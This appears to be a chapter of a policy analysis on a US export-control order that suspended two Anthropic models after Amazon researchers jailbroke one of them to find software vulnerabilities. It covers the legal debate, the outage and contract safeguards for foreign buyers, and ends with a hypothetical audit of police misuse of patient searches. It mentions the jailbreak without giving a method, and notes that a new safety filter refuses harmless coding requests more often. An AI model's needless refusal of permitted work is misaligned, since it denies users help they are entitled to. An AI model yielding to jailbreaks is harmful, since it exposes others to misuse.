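On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it on 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

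Accounts of the next day conflict. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a company source says officials called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. An administration official says the government had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model without a licence. By about 10 p.m. the company had disabled both models for everyone.

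Anthropic cut off all users because it could not tell which of them were foreign nationals. It already blocked users in China, but a user's location does not reveal her citizenship. Under the order, a Canadian on a student visa in Texas counted as foreign but an American in Paris did not. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many requests also come from customers' internal tools and automated agents, as Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes, so the provider may never deal with the person behind them. Amazon's cloud unit said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

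Officials gave more than one reason for the order. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the jailbreak, while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

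Anthropic later tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't rule out that officials knew of a greater danger. Judging by the public evidence, a narrower measure would probably have been enough. A few weeks earlier, officials had asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it had quickly done so.

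### Whether access is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS inform a company that particular exports need a licence because of a risk of military-intelligence use. BIS has often sent such "is informed" letters privately to chip companies about specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

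The legal dispute is over whether someone who sends a prompt and receives an answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is doubtful. Under the regulations, a company exports technology to a foreigner inside the United States only if it "releases" the technology, and a Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce might reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. The essay counters that programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, yet the rule on releases to foreigners leaves object code out.

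Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework plausible but thinks it fits model weights best. Some answers, such as working attack code, might also count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign access would then need proof that the safeguards could not block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

No court settled the question. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned. In its November rule on chips, BIS kept most of its older view that providing computing over a network is not an export. The US government's legal authority therefore doesn't match its practical power over a buyer. The weights in Hall 2 are more clearly an export,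 but the government can't pull them back. It ended hosted access in an evening with an order, although that access may not be an export at all.

### Eighteen days without the models

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often.

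Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases and to report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if the company breaks these commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that the final letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The law firm represented Legion, so it is not neutral, but its description is accurate and also applies to customers, who had no part in the talks.

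Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that a British member of parliament said hospitals had lost access to Fable 5. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working, so few hospitals can have depended on it. A cut-off would do far more harm to a health ministry that had built its records service on a hosted model over two years.

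### Why buyers distrust the inspector

A foreign buyer objects to audit access because it could be used for espionage and because the supplier would keep the buyer's data. In 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had used the UN weapons inspectors' monitoring system in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Even ordinary customers dislike data retention. Anthropic required 30 days' retention for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that the policy had "real costs for us with customers".

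The other objection is that a government in a trade dispute could use a minor audit finding to justify a cut-off it already wanted. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) gives two earlier examples of services withdrawn for political reasons. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost American digital services under US sanctions.

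A buyer who fears being cut off can change supplier. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, notes that Chinese systems are outside US export controls and expects many of them to match Fable 5 within months. But changing supplier has drawbacks. Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, cites research by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 46 per cent of UK organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in home markets, but 43 per cent put cost and performance above sovereignty. A hosted Chinese model would also make the buyer dependent on the Chinese government instead of the US government.

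A move to released weights would weaken the safeguards more. If the health ministry downloaded a free model to escape American pressure, it would also escape nearly every step in the graded response. Exporters who want to keep inspecting honest buyers therefore have their own reason to protect those buyers from arbitrary cut-off.

### Which protections would work

Local log storage helps against espionage, because the full logs never leave Hall 2, but it does nothing to keep a hosted model running. The French AI and Digital Council accepts that hosting on French soil might give France some leverage, but says it would not prevent a cut-off of American services.

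**Joint key-holding** can stop one side from acting alone. In a simple version, the secret key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and three holders each receive one point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one holder learns nothing about the key, but any two can draw the line and find it. Real systems use a version that works with very large whole numbers.

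Suppose the ministry's software obeys a suspension command only if two of three parties sign it: the seller, the ministry and a trustee in a third country. The seller can't suspend the system alone, and the ministry can't block a suspension that the seller and trustee both support. But this rule helps the ministry only if the system has a remote off switch, and the ministry would be safer from an arbitrary cut-off without one. The rule does little to protect the ministry if the seller hosts the system, because the seller can shut down its own servers.

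**A notice period** gives hospitals time to switch to another system. It would also give the police 30 days to copy records, so a suspension should wait until the period ends, but preserving logs and limiting functions should not. A contract can't make the Commerce Department wait. Only a licence or an agreement between governments could do that, and Washington would surely insist on an exception for emergencies. The contract can still reduce the damage from an interruption. Spencer Fane recommends remedies that increase with its length, starting with notification and lower fees, then help with migration, and finally a right to leave.

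**Independent review** would address CEPA's main complaint, that nobody knows who decides, on what evidence and by what process. The reviewer needs published criteria. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting criteria that would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first measure. Governments shouldn't leave the criteria to the companies that will be judged by them, but in June even imperfect criteria would have given both sides a specific claim to test.

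**Continuity of essential services** is the protection that depends least on another government's restraint. The health ministry already holds the model weights, so its summaries would continue through a suspension. The seller should keep sending security fixes, because withholding them would do more harm to patients than to the police. A buyer of a hosted system needs a fallback it can run itself. If emergency departments need 20,000 of the daily summaries, a fallback model that needs as much computing per summary would use about 1,330 chip-hours a day, or 56 chips running nonstop. A hundred chips would leave room for busy hours and cost about $2.5 million.

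The protection against cut-off must cover only the permitted medical use, and logging must stay on. Otherwise the interior ministry could run its own jobs on a system that nobody was allowed to stop.

### Identity searches in the health ministry's logs

In the second year, the health ministry gets the seller's agreement to add a tool that finds patients by name and date of birth. Emergency departments need it for unconscious patients who arrive without a patient number. One Monday the auditor's software reports 612 such searches from the previous week, all between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m. All came from one workstation, under 14 doctors' accounts, and none matches an appointment, referral or admission.

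The pattern suggests that a detective is using borrowed passwords. The auditor sends the ministry a query, with copies to the seller and BIS, and the duty to preserve the logs begins. Doctors continue to use the system as before.

*If it is a false alarm*, the ministry replies on Wednesday that the workstation is in the emergency department of a port hospital. The admissions software had failed, so staff wrote admissions on paper, and the night doctors shared the only working terminal. The auditor asks for evidence. The hospitals' records office converts the paper list into the codes used in the log, and 588 of the searches match. The other 24 were misspelled names, each followed by a corrected search within a minute. The ambulance service's own count of arrivals fits the list. The auditor closes the query on Friday, and the hospital adopts a procedure for the next software failure. If the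 seller had suspended the system on Monday, doctors would have lost about 83,000 hours by Friday.

*If it is a breach*, the ministry gives the same explanation, which it got from the data centre's director, but the records office finds admissions for only 9 of the 612 searches. The auditor gives two days' notice of a visit and starts a video walkthrough within the hour. The workstation is on the interior ministry's floor of the state data centre. The country's data-protection authority interviews the 14 doctors, most of whom were off duty at the time. An administrator admits that he gave their passwords to the police.

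The interior ministry says it was looking for terrorists. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether that is true, because the attestation excludes policing, even for counter-terrorism. That day she orders the health ministry to switch off the name search everywhere except in emergency departments. Its staff have to make the change themselves, and she checks it against the software's new hash and the next night's log. The technical expert confirms her findings within 72 hours, and the seller reports the breach to BIS.

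Within 14 days the health ministry replaces the passwords and moves the power to create accounts from the data centre to the hospitals' records office. The seller takes the case to arbitration. The arbitrators find a serious breach, and the bank pays out the $2.5 million guarantee, even though the health minister knew nothing about the passwords. If the sale had an export licence, BIS can also pursue the director for a false statement or an unreported change of use.

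If the searches start again, the seller can ask the emergency arbitrator for a suspension. After 30 days, the seller would stop providing new versions and support but continue the security fixes. The chips would keep summarising records for the hospitals, and perhaps for the police. If the state then shut the auditor out, the seller could end the contract and BIS could refuse future chips, but neither could switch off the ones in Hall 2.

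The interior ministry signs a statement that it has deleted the summaries it took. The auditor has no right to search the ministry's computers, so any check is up to the data-protection authority, whose director the cabinet appoints.
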